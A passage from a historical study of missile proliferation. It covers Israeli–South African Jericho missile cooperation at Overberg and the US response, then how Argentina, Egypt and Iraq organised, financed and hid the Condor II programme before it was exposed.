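A conventional warhead also made little sense on such an expensive missile, and the CIA concluded in a 1989 assessment that South Africa must have intended the missile for nuclear weapons. This was an estimate, though a reasonable one. Armscor had designed its existing bombs for aircraft and did not yet have a warhead light enough for the missile.

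### What the coast offered Israel

From its own territory, Israel could test its missiles only over the Mediterranean, a busy sea surrounded by other countries. In May 1987 an improved Jericho-2 flew more than 800 km in an Israeli test, and in September 1989 another flew nearly 1,300 km. Open ocean stretches from Overberg to Antarctica, with few ships and almost nobody on land to watch.

It is unclear how often Israel used this advantage. NTI's *South Africa Missile Chronology* (2011) cites a book by two American journalists, Burrows and Windrem, that reports at least three Jericho-2 launches at Overberg in the late 1980s. Encyclopedia Astronautica also mentions Jericho-2 flights there and counts three South African launches in the same years. Other accounts list only two launches in total, in July 1989 and November 1990. Some of these sources may well have attributed the same rocket to different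 countries. One person NTI's researchers interviewed suspected that the July 1989 launch was part of Israel's own test series.

The Israeli staff, the South African factories and the engineers travelling in both directions suggest that Israel was testing its own missile and also helping South Africa to build one. Whether it was doing one or both affects which country was sponsor and which was host. It also affects whether Israel was breaking the UN embargo, which did not clearly cover using a South African range alone.

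Press reports in 1987 put Israel's existing military contracts with South Africa at $200 million to $500 million a year, mostly for technology. That figure covers work ranging from fighter upgrades to missile boats, and no separate price for the ballistic missile work has become public.

### The threat to American aid, 1986–1987

The relationship came under serious outside pressure in October 1986, when the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and imposed sanctions on South Africa. Most of the *Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986* restricted America's own trade, but section 508 concerned other countries. It gave the president 179 days to name those violating the arms embargo, "with a view to terminating United States military assistance" to them. Being named did not automatically end a country's aid. If apartheid remained in place after a year, another section required the president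 to recommend further measures from a list of five, which included a ban on military aid to the named countries. Congress would still have had to pass a joint resolution to impose the ban.

Even so, Israel had far more to lose than anyone else, since it received $1.8 billion a year in American military grants. On 18 March 1987, two weeks before the report was due, ten senior ministers argued for five hours over what to do. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel’s Relationship with South Africa to Be Phased out* (1987) describes the debate. Ariel Sharon, the trade minister, thought Israel could stand up to the Americans. Peres, who had signed the secret agreement of 1975 and was now foreign minister, warned that Israel could not risk another quarrel with them so soon after the Pollard spy case and the Iran arms scandal. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir and Defence Minister Yitzhak Rabin supported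 Peres.

The ministers agreed to sign no new defence contracts with South Africa but to let existing ones continue. JTA's *Peres Indicates That Israel’s Decision on South Africa Was Prompted by Concern* reports that Peres defended the decision in parliament by saying that Israel would need another power to arm it for as long as the Soviet Union armed the Arab states. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Blames U.S. for Israeli Trade Curbs* quotes the South African foreign minister, Pik Botha, calling the decision "a direct result of pressure by the United States".

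The American report reached Congress on 2 April. Most of it was secret, but JTA's *U.S. Report on South Africa Says Israel Has Been Selling Weapons* (1987) quotes the three-page public summary. According to the summary, Israel appeared to have sold South Africa military systems and technical assistance "on a regular basis", and the Israeli government was probably "fully aware of most or all of the trade". The summary also named companies in France and Italy that had kept older weapons running. It found no evidence that Israel had passed on American-made weapons, but noted that nobody had inspected South Africa's Israeli-made weapons for American technology.

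In 1977 the Security Council had used softer language for existing contracts, but the State Department held that this exception "does not authorize deliveries of arms under preexisting contracts". On that reading, even with its new policy, Israel would violate the embargo whenever it delivered arms under an old contract.

The Israeli government also set no date for those contracts to expire. The UN Special Committee against Apartheid's *Recent developments concerning relations between Israel and South Africa* (1987) pointed out that secret sales could therefore continue on much the same terms as before. A second package of Israeli sanctions that September covered loans, investment and official visits but did not affect the military contracts. Missile work that had begun in the early 1980s could therefore continue under the existing contracts.

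The threat to cut aid had limited success. It secured a public commitment from Israel before Congress had cut anything, but the commitment applied to future contracts, and the work that mattered most for the missile was already under way.

### The launch of July 1989 and the NBC report

Overberg was far from other countries' radars and reporters, but satellites could still observe it. According to NTI, a Soviet satellite followed preparations for a launch in May 1989. American images showed a launch site almost identical to one in Israel's Negev desert. In January, the US government had received a report of Israeli help that officials called "very reliable". When the US ambassador raised the subject in Tel Aviv, he was told it was none of Washington's business. The *Washington Times* described the coming test in June, about two weeks before it happened.

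On 5 July Armscor announced that it had successfully tested a booster rocket. By most accounts the rocket flew about 1,450 km to the south-east, although NTI's chronology gives 1,620 km. The US Defense Intelligence Agency assessed it that day as a "probable" short-range ballistic missile, and added that a high-level Israeli delegation had probably attended if Israel and South Africa were working together. American intelligence officials found that the exhaust plume looked strikingly like that of Israel's Jericho missile. Comparing plumes can identify the type of engine, but not who built it or whose engineers fired it.

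NBC News made the partnership a public issue on 25 October 1989. Citing anonymous intelligence sources, it reported that Israel was helping South Africa produce a nuclear missile in exchange for enriched uranium and the use of a long-range test site. It named an Israeli firm, Urdan, as the front company for the technology. Shamir said there was "no truth" in the report, while his defence ministry hinted that some cooperation might be continuing under old contracts.

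American officials soon confirmed part of the story. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes a newspaper account in which the officials said South Africa had built and flown the missile with technology acquired from Israel. CIA officials told members of Congress in a closed briefing that missile cooperation had been extensive in recent years, but they did not confirm that the two countries were developing nuclear weapons together. The claim about enriched uranium still rested on NBC's unnamed sources.

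President George H. W. Bush raised the matter with Shamir at the White House on 15 November, in a conversation his aides called "unusually direct". The same day, American prosecutors announced charges against five people for trying to send gyroscopes to Armscor through an Israeli front company. The gyroscopes were reportedly for anti-tank missiles, so the case did not prove the Jericho connection, but it revealed another route through Israel. IBM had already held up the sale of large computers to Israel for fear that the technology would end up in South Africa.

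Congress had written the threat into law three years earlier, but it did not cut Israel's aid. In December, the Christian Science Monitor opinion article *Stop Israel's Secret Help In Arming South Africa* complained that the intelligence reports had drawn "barely a whimper" from Congress.

Polakow-Suransky dates the decline of the relationship from this episode, though it was slow at first. South Africa launched a second rocket on 19 November 1990. In May 1991, American satellites detected preparations for a third launch, which apparently never took place.

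### Sanctions for Armscor, a waiver for Israel

By then the United States had a law for such cases, the missile sanctions act of November 1990. The Bush administration had opposed an earlier version. In October 1989 Richard Clarke, an assistant secretary of state, warned a House panel that mandatory sanctions might force the United States to end various programmes with Israel.

In the autumn of 1991 the State Department imposed two-year sanctions on Armscor for importing missile technology from Israel. The sanctions included a ban on selling anything to the United States. Sokolski considered the evidence conclusive because Israeli officials had admitted exporting Jericho-1 missiles. Most other accounts refer to missile components and to the newer Jericho-2, so it is unclear what the Israelis had admitted.

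The law applied to exporters as well as importers. American intelligence agencies had found that Israel exported key missile components to South Africa, but in late October Bush waived the penalty. Israel had promised to control its missile exports after the administration threatened the Pentagon's contracts with Israeli firms. In January 1992 it announced that it would follow the MTCR guidelines and end its ballistic missile cooperation with South Africa.

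The difference is better explained by the expected harm to American interests than by what the two had done, since they were the two ends of a single trade and the exporter is normally the main concern of an export-control regime. The Middle East peace conference in Madrid was days away when Bush signed the waiver, and sanctions on Israel could have upset it. American trade with South Africa's arms industry was already under embargo, and Sokolski recalls that officials expected sanctions on Armscor to do no additional harm, which is why they issued the notice without telling the president.

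They had misjudged that. President F. W. de Klerk telephoned Bush within 48 hours to protest. Bush was trying to get other sanctions lifted as South Africa moved towards majority rule, and he was annoyed to learn that his government had just added one. A senior State Department official hurriedly offered to remove the sanctions if South Africa limited itself to peaceful space rockets under inspection. Sokolski and others successfully fought the offer, arguing that the production lines were almost identical and that a launcher could be reprogrammed as a weapon within hours.

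Israel and South Africa both eventually promised to follow the same export rules. Israel kept its missiles, but the Americans now wanted South Africa to give up its rockets altogether.

### How the rocket programme ended

Clarke and Sokolski were two of the three officials who flew to Cape Town to negotiate. They told the South Africans that the United States would support their membership of the MTCR only if they abandoned the space launcher. The South Africans refused, saying they had invested too much to stop.

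At dinner that evening, Pik Botha asked what his country would get in return. Sokolski replied that it would get up to a billion dollars and more than 1,000 trained engineers, which it already had and was wasting on the rocket. A RAND Corporation study he had commissioned found that no country could profit from launching satellites in such a small market. Members of parliament at the table had heard only that the project would make money.

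The South African government stopped subsidising the programme and told its managers to find customers. They spent a year looking in Europe without success. Meanwhile, International Monetary Fund officials indicated that new loans would be difficult while the spending continued. On 30 June 1993 the government announced that it was giving up the launcher.

Sokolski calls this a direct result of American policy. He helped write that policy, but Western diplomats told reporters much the same at the time. They also cited a fear that a government led by the African National Congress might share missile technology with Libya or other states friendly to the party. South Africa also had less use for a long-range missile by then. The last Cuban troops had left Angola in May 1991, and the nuclear bombs that the missile might have carried no longer existed.

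The companies involved dismantled rocket parts, filled in production pits and collected technical files from their subcontractors. The United States contributed $500,000 towards demolishing the engine test site at Rooi Els. In October 1994 the two governments signed an agreement ending the missile programme, and South Africa joined the MTCR on 13 September 1995.

### What South Africa disclosed

In September 1989, soon after taking office, de Klerk decided to end the bomb programme. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 without admitting that it had ever built a weapon. Waldo Stumpf later explained that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Its denials were already losing credibility. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since ‘70s Told* (1990) had reported that, according to newly released CIA documents, South Africa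 had been working on nuclear weapons since at least the mid-1970s.

On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six of seven planned nuclear devices and had since dismantled them. He denied any foreign help, although South Africa had received tritium from Israel. He said the country had been ready to test a medium-range rocket in the late 1980s, but he described it as a satellite launcher and did not connect it with the bomb.

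The IAEA had been inspecting since 1991, and its main task was to check whether South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium. At first the declared amount differed significantly from the agency's estimate. The inspectors traced the discrepancies to how South Africa had kept its accounts, and in September 1993 the agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount the enrichment plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration.

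That finding also makes it unlikely that South Africa was giving Israel a steady supply of highly enriched uranium in exchange for missiles, as the NBC report could be taken to mean. A large quantity should then have been missing, and the inspectors found no such gap. Their estimate was based on old plant records, so it cannot exclude a small transfer, and it does not cover natural uranium.

The inspectors could do much less to trace what had come into South Africa. They could examine the remains of the weapons and talk to the people who had made them, but South Africa barred them from investigating foreign suppliers. Overberg was largely outside their remit because the agency has no mandate to inspect missiles. American officials dealt with the rockets separately and aimed to have the equipment destroyed. They had little reason to publish where it had come from, because they had just excused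 Israel from sanctions for supplying it.

An American official said privately that the South African authorities had resisted nuclear disclosure partly to avoid exposing their cooperation with Israel. In March 1994, sixteen former weapons scientists threatened to reveal secrets unless they received $1 million in benefits. Armscor obtained a court order to silence them, telling the court that their revelations could endanger South Africa's talks on joining the MTCR.

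Israel lifted its ban on new arms contracts after seven years, once Nelson Mandela's government was in office, according to JTA's *Israel Lifts Arms Embargo on S. Africa*. The papers describing the Israelis at Overberg and their cover stories became widely known only in 2010, when Polakow-Suransky published his book.

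## Condor II: how Argentina, Egypt and Iraq divided the work, 1979–1987

Argentina's armed forces turned to missiles when foreign governments were becoming reluctant to arm them. They had seized power in March 1976 and were waging a "dirty war" against suspected opponents at home. In 1978 they nearly went to war with Chile over a disputed sea border. On 10 August 1979 the head of the air force, Omar Graffigna, signed a secret "Satellite Development Plan". According to a chronology by NTI (2010), this became the plan for the Condor missiles.

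### From the Condor I to the Condor II

Argentina's National Space Research Commission had launched small research rockets since the 1960s, some of them with NASA. In 1973 military officers replaced the commission's civilian specialists, and the secrecy that followed kept out many of the country's best scientists.

The Condor I began as one of these research rockets. The air force wanted to turn it into a single-stage missile that could carry 400 kg about 150 km. In 1979 or 1980 it hired Consen, a Swiss-based engineering company with close ties to the West German aerospace firm Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB). MBB officially worked on a "weather research rocket", allegedly so that missile technicians could enter Argentina without arousing suspicion.

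Graffigna also had a small commission study whether Argentina could build a nuclear warhead for a medium-range missile. After two years it concluded that the air force could not get the enriched uranium or plutonium, and development continued with conventional warheads.

The Falklands War made the air force much more ambitious. Argentina invaded the British-held islands on 2 April 1982 and surrendered ten weeks later. France stopped its arms deliveries early in the war, leaving Argentina with only five Exocets, the French missiles that proved so dangerous to British ships. According to NTI's overview of the programme, the air force was also badly prepared for flights of more than 400 miles over water. A longer-range missile could hit the islands from the mainland without putting pilots at risk.

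Soon after Argentina's surrender in the Falklands, about 50 air force veterans of the war spent 70 days discussing what had gone wrong. They particularly resented their dependence on France. They drew up a ten-year plan with four large projects, including the Condor II, a two-stage missile meant to carry about 500 kg roughly 1,000 km. But Argentina could not build such a missile alone, so the programme needed even more foreign suppliers than the Exocet had.

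### How the partners divided the work

By 1984 the air force chief, Teodoro Waldner, was running out of money for the project. Iraq had money, despite the cost of its war with Iran, but it lacked the factories and engineers to develop a missile. It agreed to join if the missile could fly at least five times as far as the Condor I, far enough to reach Tehran or Tel Aviv.

A missile of that range would require technology that American and British officials were likely to notice. The Iraqis therefore suggested using Egypt as an intermediary. Egypt was on good terms with the United States and wanted its own missile to match Israel's Jericho-2.

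FAS's *Badr-2000*, titled after the Egyptian and Iraqi name for the missile, describes a division of labour in which Argentina would develop the production site, Egypt would procure the technology and Iraq would pay. Argentina also contributed its European contacts from the Condor I and was to test the prototypes. In practice, all three countries were both sponsors and hosts, because each wanted its own missiles and factory.

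The partners made a series of agreements rather than signing a single treaty, and several of these were with companies in the Consen group. The table combines the agreements that NTI, FAS and the CIA list.

| Date | Parties | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 1984 | Egypt's defence ministry and IFAT, a Consen company | A plant for rocket engines, and the design of a missile with a conventional warhead |
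| October 1984 | Argentina and an Egyptian delegation representing Iraq | A $3.2 billion programme, with 200 missiles each for Egypt and Iraq and the means to make more |
| 14 December 1984 | Argentina's air force, Consen, IFAT and two other companies | Cooperation and exports of technology and materials, overseen by Argentina's defence ministry |
| Mid-July 1987 | An Iraqi state agency and Condor Projekt AG, a Consen company | Building designs, equipment and raw materials for Iraq's own plants |
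| 1987 | Iraq and its suppliers | 17 complete missiles with ground equipment |

Iraq had been promised 200 missiles, but by the time of the last contract, after delays, it was trying to secure at least a few.

### The three plants

Argentina's plant was at Falda del Carmen, a village of about 100 people outside the city of Córdoba. BOWAS, a German-Austrian company, began building it in 1979. NTI's guide to Argentine missile sites describes a row of reinforced bunkers set into the hills, where engineers could design and manufacture complete missiles. Sources differ on whether the plant was completed in 1983, 1984 or early 1986. These dates may refer to different stages of construction, since builders didn't finish the facilities for making propulsion systems until the end of 1985.

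Egypt's plant was known as Factory 17. Argentina had agreed to send Egypt 44 rocket motors and four more for testing, but it delivered less than a third of them. NTI's chronology lists 12 shipped between 1985 and 1988, while Argentina's defence minister, Oscar Camilión, gave the number as 14 in an interview with the Los Angeles Times (1993).

Iraq began building its own plants in mid-1987 under the name Project 395. The CIA's *Iraqi Ballistic Missile Developments* (1990), a top-secret assessment later released with many deletions, says most of the construction was for the Condor II. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least three production sites, plus a research centre in northern Iraq. With West European help, Iraq put up more than 70 buildings for its missile projects in under three years.

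The CIA found the Iraqi facilities similar to Argentina's and "almost identical" to Egypt's. Camilión thought the Argentine and Iraqi plants were identical and called them part of a "parallel project". Copying a plant saved design work and made any one partner's withdrawal less final. In 1990 the CIA worried that Argentine and Egyptian engineers could train in Iraq and then start production at home with little or no warning, even if their governments had claimed to withdraw.

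### Who paid

Who paid for all this is much harder to establish. According to NTI's overview, Iraq agreed to provide just over three-quarters of the money, which would be about $2.4 billion of a $3.2 billion programme. The CIA believed that Iraq had sent Egypt "partial financing" in return for some of the first missiles, but it did not know the exact terms. Camilión doubted that Iraq or Egypt had directly helped to finance Argentina's part, although he allowed that "there may have been funds of Arab origin". He had become defence minister only in 1993, long after the contracts, so his doubts carry limited weight.

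Saudi Arabia may also have contributed money. In April 1984 an internal memo at the American company Honeywell recorded a consultant's claim that the Saudis had given IFAT $1 billion, which was going into Swiss banks. He also worked for IFAT and was arranging a contract between it and Honeywell, so he had a reason to make IFAT look rich. The CIA also thought Saudi money was probably helping to fund Iraq's missile work, but gave no amount.

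The $3.2 billion seems to be the planned price of 400 missiles and the factories to make more. The partners probably never paid all of it, since they received so little of what they had ordered. By 1990 the CIA estimated that Iraq had invested "well over a billion dollars" in ballistic missiles of all kinds, including its modified Soviet Scuds.

According to NTI's chronology, MBB gave its employees extravagant bonuses and paid well above market prices for missile parts. NTI suggests that Consen's staff may have overpaid to stay on good terms with their former employers, who were now their suppliers. By 1987 or early 1988, Iraq suspected its partners of siphoning off funds. Iraq had used intermediaries to hide its role from suppliers, which also made it hard to check what the suppliers had charged.

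From February 1988, the Atlanta branch of an Italian bank, Banca Nazionale del Lavoro, also financed between $600 million and $1 billion of Iraqi orders for the Condor II and other military programmes. The branch lent the money to Iraq's central bank, and some of it reached the Iraqi agency that had contracted with Consen.

### How the Consen group worked

Consen was nominally independent, but it hired more than ten of MBB's senior missile experts and used MBB's offices, reportedly for weeks at a time. In another account, American officials warned MBB to leave the Condor project, and MBB responded by furloughing more than 30 managers and engineers to set up a special company for the project. If that account is right, MBB used Consen to stay involved. The West German government owned part of MBB until 1989, so MBB's role was awkward for the government too.

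The group then divided the work among several companies, most of them in the Swiss town of Zug. IFAT, the Institute for Advanced Technology, opened there in August 1983 and signed its contract with Egypt six months later. Desintec, an IFAT subsidiary, commissioned technical studies. Condor Projekt AG signed the 1987 contract with Iraq and later dropped "Condor" from its name. Other firms in the network were in Argentina, Austria, West Germany, Britain and New Jersey. In early 1988 Consen's head, the former MBB employee Ekkehard Schrotz, began sending missile technology through a second office in Monaco, where regulation was looser.

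The group bought what it needed from established manufacturers. The journalist Alan Friedman summarised an internal Consen document of June 1987 that listed the main ones:

- MBB, in West Germany, for guidance systems and general missile expertise
- SNIA-BPD, an Italian subsidiary of Fiat, for rocket motors and fuel
- MAN, in West Germany, for the vehicles that would carry and launch the missile
- Sagem, in France, for navigation systems
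- Bofors, in Sweden, and Wegmann, in West Germany, as further contractors

NTI's overview names a second Swedish firm, Saab-Scania, as a supplier of launch technology for the Condor I. Being on Consen's list does not prove that a company delivered anything or knew who the final customer was. MBB later said it had left in 1985 after realising the project was military. But it also admitted carrying out a feasibility study for the Condor II as late as 1987, and its subsidiary Transtechnica kept delivering until mid-1986.

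The last step was to move the engineers. On 11 June 1985 Karl Adolf Hammer, a director at MBB, met the Argentine brigadier in charge of the Córdoba site. Hammer said political pressure at home and abroad prevented MBB from continuing, and offered to relocate the project, with a group of MBB experts working in the customer's country. According to the BBC, 150 scientists from West Germany, France and Italy arrived at Falda del Carmen early in 1986. NTI's overview gives a similar number for all the West European engineers who contributed to the Condor II, so some of them may never have lived in Argentina.

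Hammer's offer is the clearest evidence that the programme used a host country to escape political pressure. The pressure led MBB to withdraw officially, but it also gave the company a reason to send its people to a place where the West German government had much less control over them. Hammer later became a director of IFAT.

### What each government could see

Officials who review exports usually look at the product, the buyer and the destination. The Condor II partners could disguise any of these by adding another country to the supply chain.

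The West German government could see a weather rocket and, later, some engineers who had left MBB to work for a Swiss company. The engineers' most valuable export was their knowledge, which customs officers could not inspect. Even in 1989 a West German minister of state, Erich Riedl, maintained that "nothing illegal has taken place".

American technology passed through Italy and Britain. An American subsidiary of a British company sold the Italian company SNIA machines for mixing solid fuel, some of which went on to the Argentine air force. In 1983 SNIA legally sold three such machines to the Condor programme. The United States had approved of Italy as a customer but had much less influence over what an Italian company then did with the technology.

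Honeywell's warhead study took an even longer route. Egypt had asked the State Department for a type of explosive weapon, supposedly to clear mines from the desert, but the department refused. In March 1984 IFAT, a Swiss institute, ordered a study of the same kind of weapon from Honeywell's British subsidiary. The consultant assured Honeywell that IFAT would remove the company's name and logos before passing the report to Egypt.

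Britain had even more reason to care. In 1984, two years after the Falklands War, it still had an arms embargo on Argentina and was watching for weapons that could reach the islands. Yet that year the British defence firm Hunting Engineering calculated the expected performance of the Condor I for Desintec, a Swiss client. It is unclear whether Hunting knew that the missile was Argentine.

France was in a similar position. It had embargoed Argentina during the war, and the French company Sagem later appeared on Consen's list of contractors. Italy is a weaker case for concealment, because its military intelligence service reportedly knew by 1985 that SNIA was involved.

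American equipment may also have reached the project through South Africa. A Pennsylvania company, International Signal and Control, broke American export law by shipping missile technology there from 1984 to 1988, apparently with the CIA's acquiescence. Some of it reportedly ended up in Iraq's part of the Condor II.

Argentina's own government was partly shielded as well. Camilión doubted that it had ever had "too direct a contact with Iraq" and described the Iraqi side as "a diffuse area managed by the companies" that supplied the technology. This is plausible for the paperwork, since Egypt had signed on Iraq's behalf, but less so for the senior politicians. Early in 1986, Foreign Minister Dante Caputo and a former defence official discussed with the king of Morocco how Morocco could be Argentina's gateway to Iraq, although the published account does not connect their visit with missiles.

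The secrecy worked better against export officials than against intelligence services. British, Israeli and American intelligence knew of the Condor II by 1984, and Margaret Thatcher began pressing the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, to end his country's involvement. But individual shipments were still hard to stop, because before the MTCR the supplier countries had no common rule against selling to such a programme.

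### Secrecy inside Argentina

The air force ran the Condor programme from the beginning and kept control of it when democracy returned under President Raúl Alfonsín in December 1983. Early in 1984 Waldner told Alfonsín and a few other senior civilians about the missile, because the air force was now under civilian authority and could no longer limit knowledge of it to a small group of officers. Defence Minister Raúl Borrás visited Falda del Carmen that July.

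Alfonsín could have cancelled the project but approved it in secret. On 9 April 1985 he and three ministers signed Decree 604, which authorised the contracts from the previous December and the export of motors to Egypt. The decree described both Condors as part of the air force's "Satellite Plan".

On 13 August 1987 Alfonsín signed a second secret decree, number 1315. According to NTI's chronology, which draws on Argentine books of the 1990s, the decree allowed the project to continue and accepted the relocation of missile industry from abroad to Argentina. It also approved INTESA, a state-supported company that would take part in the work.

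The plan to move production to Argentina was older than the MTCR. Hammer had offered to move the project in June 1985, and the defence ministry had proposed INTESA in April 1986. But Alfonsín signed four months after the MTCR began, and the new export rules may have made him more willing to do so. If European firms could no longer export missile parts, Argentina could try to bring the production to its own territory.

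Creating INTESA did not give Argentina full control of the Falda del Carmen plant. Officials then discussed whether an Argentine or a German should manage it, and a German named Gutekendorf ran it until 1990.

Alfonsín had several reasons to go along with the air force. His government saw the missile as a way to attract West European technology, and the project brought in foreign money. He also faced army revolts over the prosecution of officers for crimes during the dirty war. During the second revolt, in January 1988, air force planes flew over the rebels' positions to show support for him. NTI says this may have been in return for his support of the Condor, though there is no direct evidence of a bargain.

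The secrecy was also inconsistent, and the decrees hid the contracts and foreign partners better than the missile itself. In June 1985, two months after the first decree, the air force displayed a smaller Condor at the Paris air show, with a brochure that credited MBB's research. In December the magazine *Asuntos Militares* published technical details and a schedule, and said Argentina would join the "ballistic missile club" by 1990. It had interviewed the brigadier who was about to take charge of development.

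### Was it a satellite launcher?

Argentina officially said that the Condor II would put satellites into orbit. In July 1988 a defence ministry spokesperson said that Argentina and Egypt had been cooperating for two years on launchers for weather and communications satellites, and denied any agreement with Iraq. The figure of two years was wrong, because Alfonsín had approved the Egyptian deal more than three years before that statement. The denial about Iraq may have been technically correct, since Egypt had signed on Iraq's behalf.

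The satellite explanation given to foreign critics had some basis in fact. The air force's secret plan of 1979 had used the word "satellite", and Argentina had a history of space research. FAS describes proposals for a three-stage version that could have carried small payloads into space. Michael Hardin, a former CIA analyst, said in 2000 that the Condor II was also the basis for larger designs, including a space launcher. Most of the twenty engineers who built a small Argentine satellite, which a Russian rocket launched in 1996, had worked on the Condor.

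Argentina may well have hoped to build a space rocket from the same technology, but Egypt and Iraq were paying for a missile. Iraq had set the range based on which cities it wanted to reach. The 400 rockets planned were far more than anyone needed for launching satellites, and a satellite launcher would not have required mobile launch vehicles or a study of explosive warheads. Officials at Argentina's military aircraft factory had acknowledged in August 1985 that the Condor had potential military uses.

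The space commission drew up its first plan for an Argentine space programme only in late 1987, eight years after Graffigna's "Satellite Development Plan". Foreign pressure was growing by then, and the air force invited Alfonsín to see Falda del Carmen. He was reportedly impressed, and said "it looks like we are in a developed country".

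## How Condor II was exposed and dismantled, 1987–1993

According to NTI, the London *Sunday Times* published the first account of the Condor II in 1984, using British government sources. Trade-press articles followed in August and December 1985, but NTI's summaries of them mention no Egyptian or Iraqi partner. Egypt's role seems to have become public only in December 1987, when the *Financial Times* reported that Egypt and Argentina were planning a long-range missile.

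Several intelligence services had known about the project since the mid-1980s, but the United States at first had other priorities. A former Argentine defence official recalled that in 1984 the American ambassador looked into an arms shipment from Argentina to Iran but never mentioned the Condor. By late 1987 the CIA had discovered that American companies were working with Fiat's subsidiary SNIA, and American officials could now cite the MTCR when they complained to their allies.

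### Private pressure on SNIA

The Americans first tried to stop SNIA quietly. The Los Angeles Times' *3rd World Missiles Linked to German, Italian Firms* reported that the Pentagon had barred the company from doing business with two American defence firms for six months in 1987 and 1988. In January 1988 the State Department asked for permission to brief the Italian government using National Security Agency material. Early that year, Italian officials found four stabiliser fins made for the Condor, and their government, under American pressure, ordered them destroyed.

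The ban ended in April 1988, and American officials later told the newspaper that it seemed to have failed. The Pentagon apparently lifted the ban because SNIA was a promising partner for President Reagan's space-defence programme.

Fin production in Italy stalled. At the end of the year Albino Bertolina, who was in charge of it, decided to make the fins and the airframes at Falda del Carmen in Argentina instead. The pressure had worked on the supplier, but the programme's host country was ready to take over the work.

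People working on Condor II were also attacked. On 27 May 1988 a bomb destroyed the car of Ekkehard Schrotz, the head of Consen. The Guardians of Islam, an obscure pro-Iranian group, claimed responsibility, but others blamed the Mossad, and it is still unclear who did it. The next month an intruder searched Consen's files in Zug. Late that year another bomb exploded in front of a truck that was due to take German and Italian technicians to Egypt's Factory 17.

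### The Helmy case

On 24 June 1988 American customs officers seized a box of carbon material that was about to go aboard an Egyptian military transport plane near Baltimore. The Los Angeles Times' *5 Cited in Plot to Ship Missile Components* describes the scheme prosecutors alleged. Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born American, was a rocket propulsion specialist at Aerojet near Sacramento with a secret security clearance. He allegedly had James Huffman, who worked in marketing for another aerospace firm, buy the material and send it to Baltimore. Lieutenant Colonel Mohamed Mohamed of the Egyptian air force would then arrange the flight.

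An Egyptian colonel allegedly directed the operation from Salzburg, where two of Consen's affiliates had offices. Helmy and his wife allegedly received more than $1 million from Switzerland between December 1987 and March 1988.

Prosecutors claimed that Egyptian planes had already flown out several shipments between March and the arrests, according to the order in *United States v. Helmy* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 1989). The network also had an embassy's protection. It used diplomatic cars and an embassy building, and American officials had to release Mohamed because he had diplomatic immunity.

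Helmy pleaded not guilty that July. The defence demanded government documents explaining why the materials were on the export-control lists, but in May 1989 the judge ruled that the listing was a political question that courts should not review. Helmy then pleaded guilty to one count of illegally exporting about 420 pounds of carbon material, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Egypt’s Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea*. He received 46 months in prison and a fine of more than $350,000, and Huffman received 41 months. NTI's overview dates the plea to 1991, but this must be a mistake, because the Congressional Record index in govinfo's *Helmy, Abdelkader* lists a news report of the plea by 23 June 1989.

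In September 1989 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told the prosecutors that without Helmy and his associates "completion of the Cóndor missile program is doubtful". The agency was writing for one side in a criminal case and may have exaggerated. American officials were still complaining the following winter that German and Italian help was reaching the project, so the historian Owen Sirrs overstated the indictment's effect when he concluded that it "broke up the Condor II network".

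The case probably did more damage through publicity. The CIA (1988) had written in a secret paper that April that Iraq was probably paying for most of Egypt's Condor work. By July, the press was reporting much the same. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988) reported that the authorities believed Helmy's materials were for a weapon Iraq would use against Iran. The Christian Science Monitor mentioned Argentine technical help and possible Iraqi financing. *U.S. News & World Report* reported the plan to give Egypt and Iraq 200 missiles each, and Argentina's defence ministry had to issue a denial.

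### The European companies become a scandal

Reporters then began investigating the suppliers. Alan Friedman's 1988 book *Agnelli and the Network of Italian Power* described Fiat's connection to the Argentine missile. The American embassy in Rome told the State Department in September that it would answer questions about the book with "no comment". The West German magazine *Stern* reported in August that MBB had earned more than $250 million from the project, and that Consen had supplied about 200 technicians.

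Friedman returned to the subject in the *Financial Times* in the autumn of 1989, reporting with a colleague that the Atlanta branch of Banca Nazionale del Lavoro had given Iraq unauthorised credits that Iraq used for military purchases. In November he described Consen's list of contractors. Fiat denied any involvement in Condor II but acknowledged that SNIA had worked with MBB on the smaller Condor I.

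Iraq was still trying to buy equipment in the meantime. In October 1988 American officials blocked an order for solid rocket fuel mixers that a US subsidiary of the British food-processing firm APV was going to build. Similar machines had reached Argentina through SNIA five years earlier, before the MTCR existed. The blocked sale seems to have become public only a year later, so the refusal mattered more to the Iraqi programme than the publicity did.

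The most damaging report was *The Condor Conspiracy*, a documentary that the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast on 10 April 1989. In it Ehud Barak, then deputy chief of Israel's general staff, accused MBB of being "responsible for the overall planning" of the missile. West German customs officers had raided MBB's offices a few days earlier. Defence Minister Rupert Scholz told the Israelis that his government did not yet have enough information but would investigate. An unnamed source in the West German foreign ministry said some officials in Bonn must already have known, given how close MBB was to the government. Company sources admitted that MBB was still supplying a missile laboratory in northern Iraq.

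Britain had been surprisingly restrained, given that the Falklands were a likely target. In October 1988, a Foreign Office minister said in a parliamentary answer that the Condor II was a "subject of concern" and fell within the MTCR's limits (Hansard, 1988). The following March, an MP asked whether the government would seek a ministerial meeting with West Germany about the aerospace companies. William Waldegrave answered "No", saying that officials already discussed the MTCR regularly (Hansard, 1989). Less than a month later, he expressed concern in the BBC film that Argentina could aim the missile at the Falklands.

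Prosecutors had little success against the companies. On 29 July 1989 Italian police detained nine men, described as former SNIA technicians, and seized missile parts from warehouses. In November 1992 the authorities dropped all the charges, because the men had done the work before Italy had a law on exporting military technology. This ended a case that might have established who had supplied what. In Germany, investigations of several firms were still open in early 1991.

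The scandal still made the business very hard to continue. Consen filed for bankruptcy in Switzerland on 30 June 1989. By November 1990 most of the group was in liquidation, and the missile specialists from MBB had retired because of bad publicity, government pressure and threats to their safety.

### Pressure on Argentina and Egypt

The MTCR's members named the Condor II a "project of concern" at their first plenary meeting, in Rome on 8 and 9 September 1988, and agreed to make blocking it a priority through export controls and diplomacy. Members use such meetings partly to exchange intelligence on missile programmes, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

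The United States did not use all its leverage, however. Argentina was renegotiating its foreign debt that month, and the Reagan administration was apparently unwilling to raise the missile in those talks.

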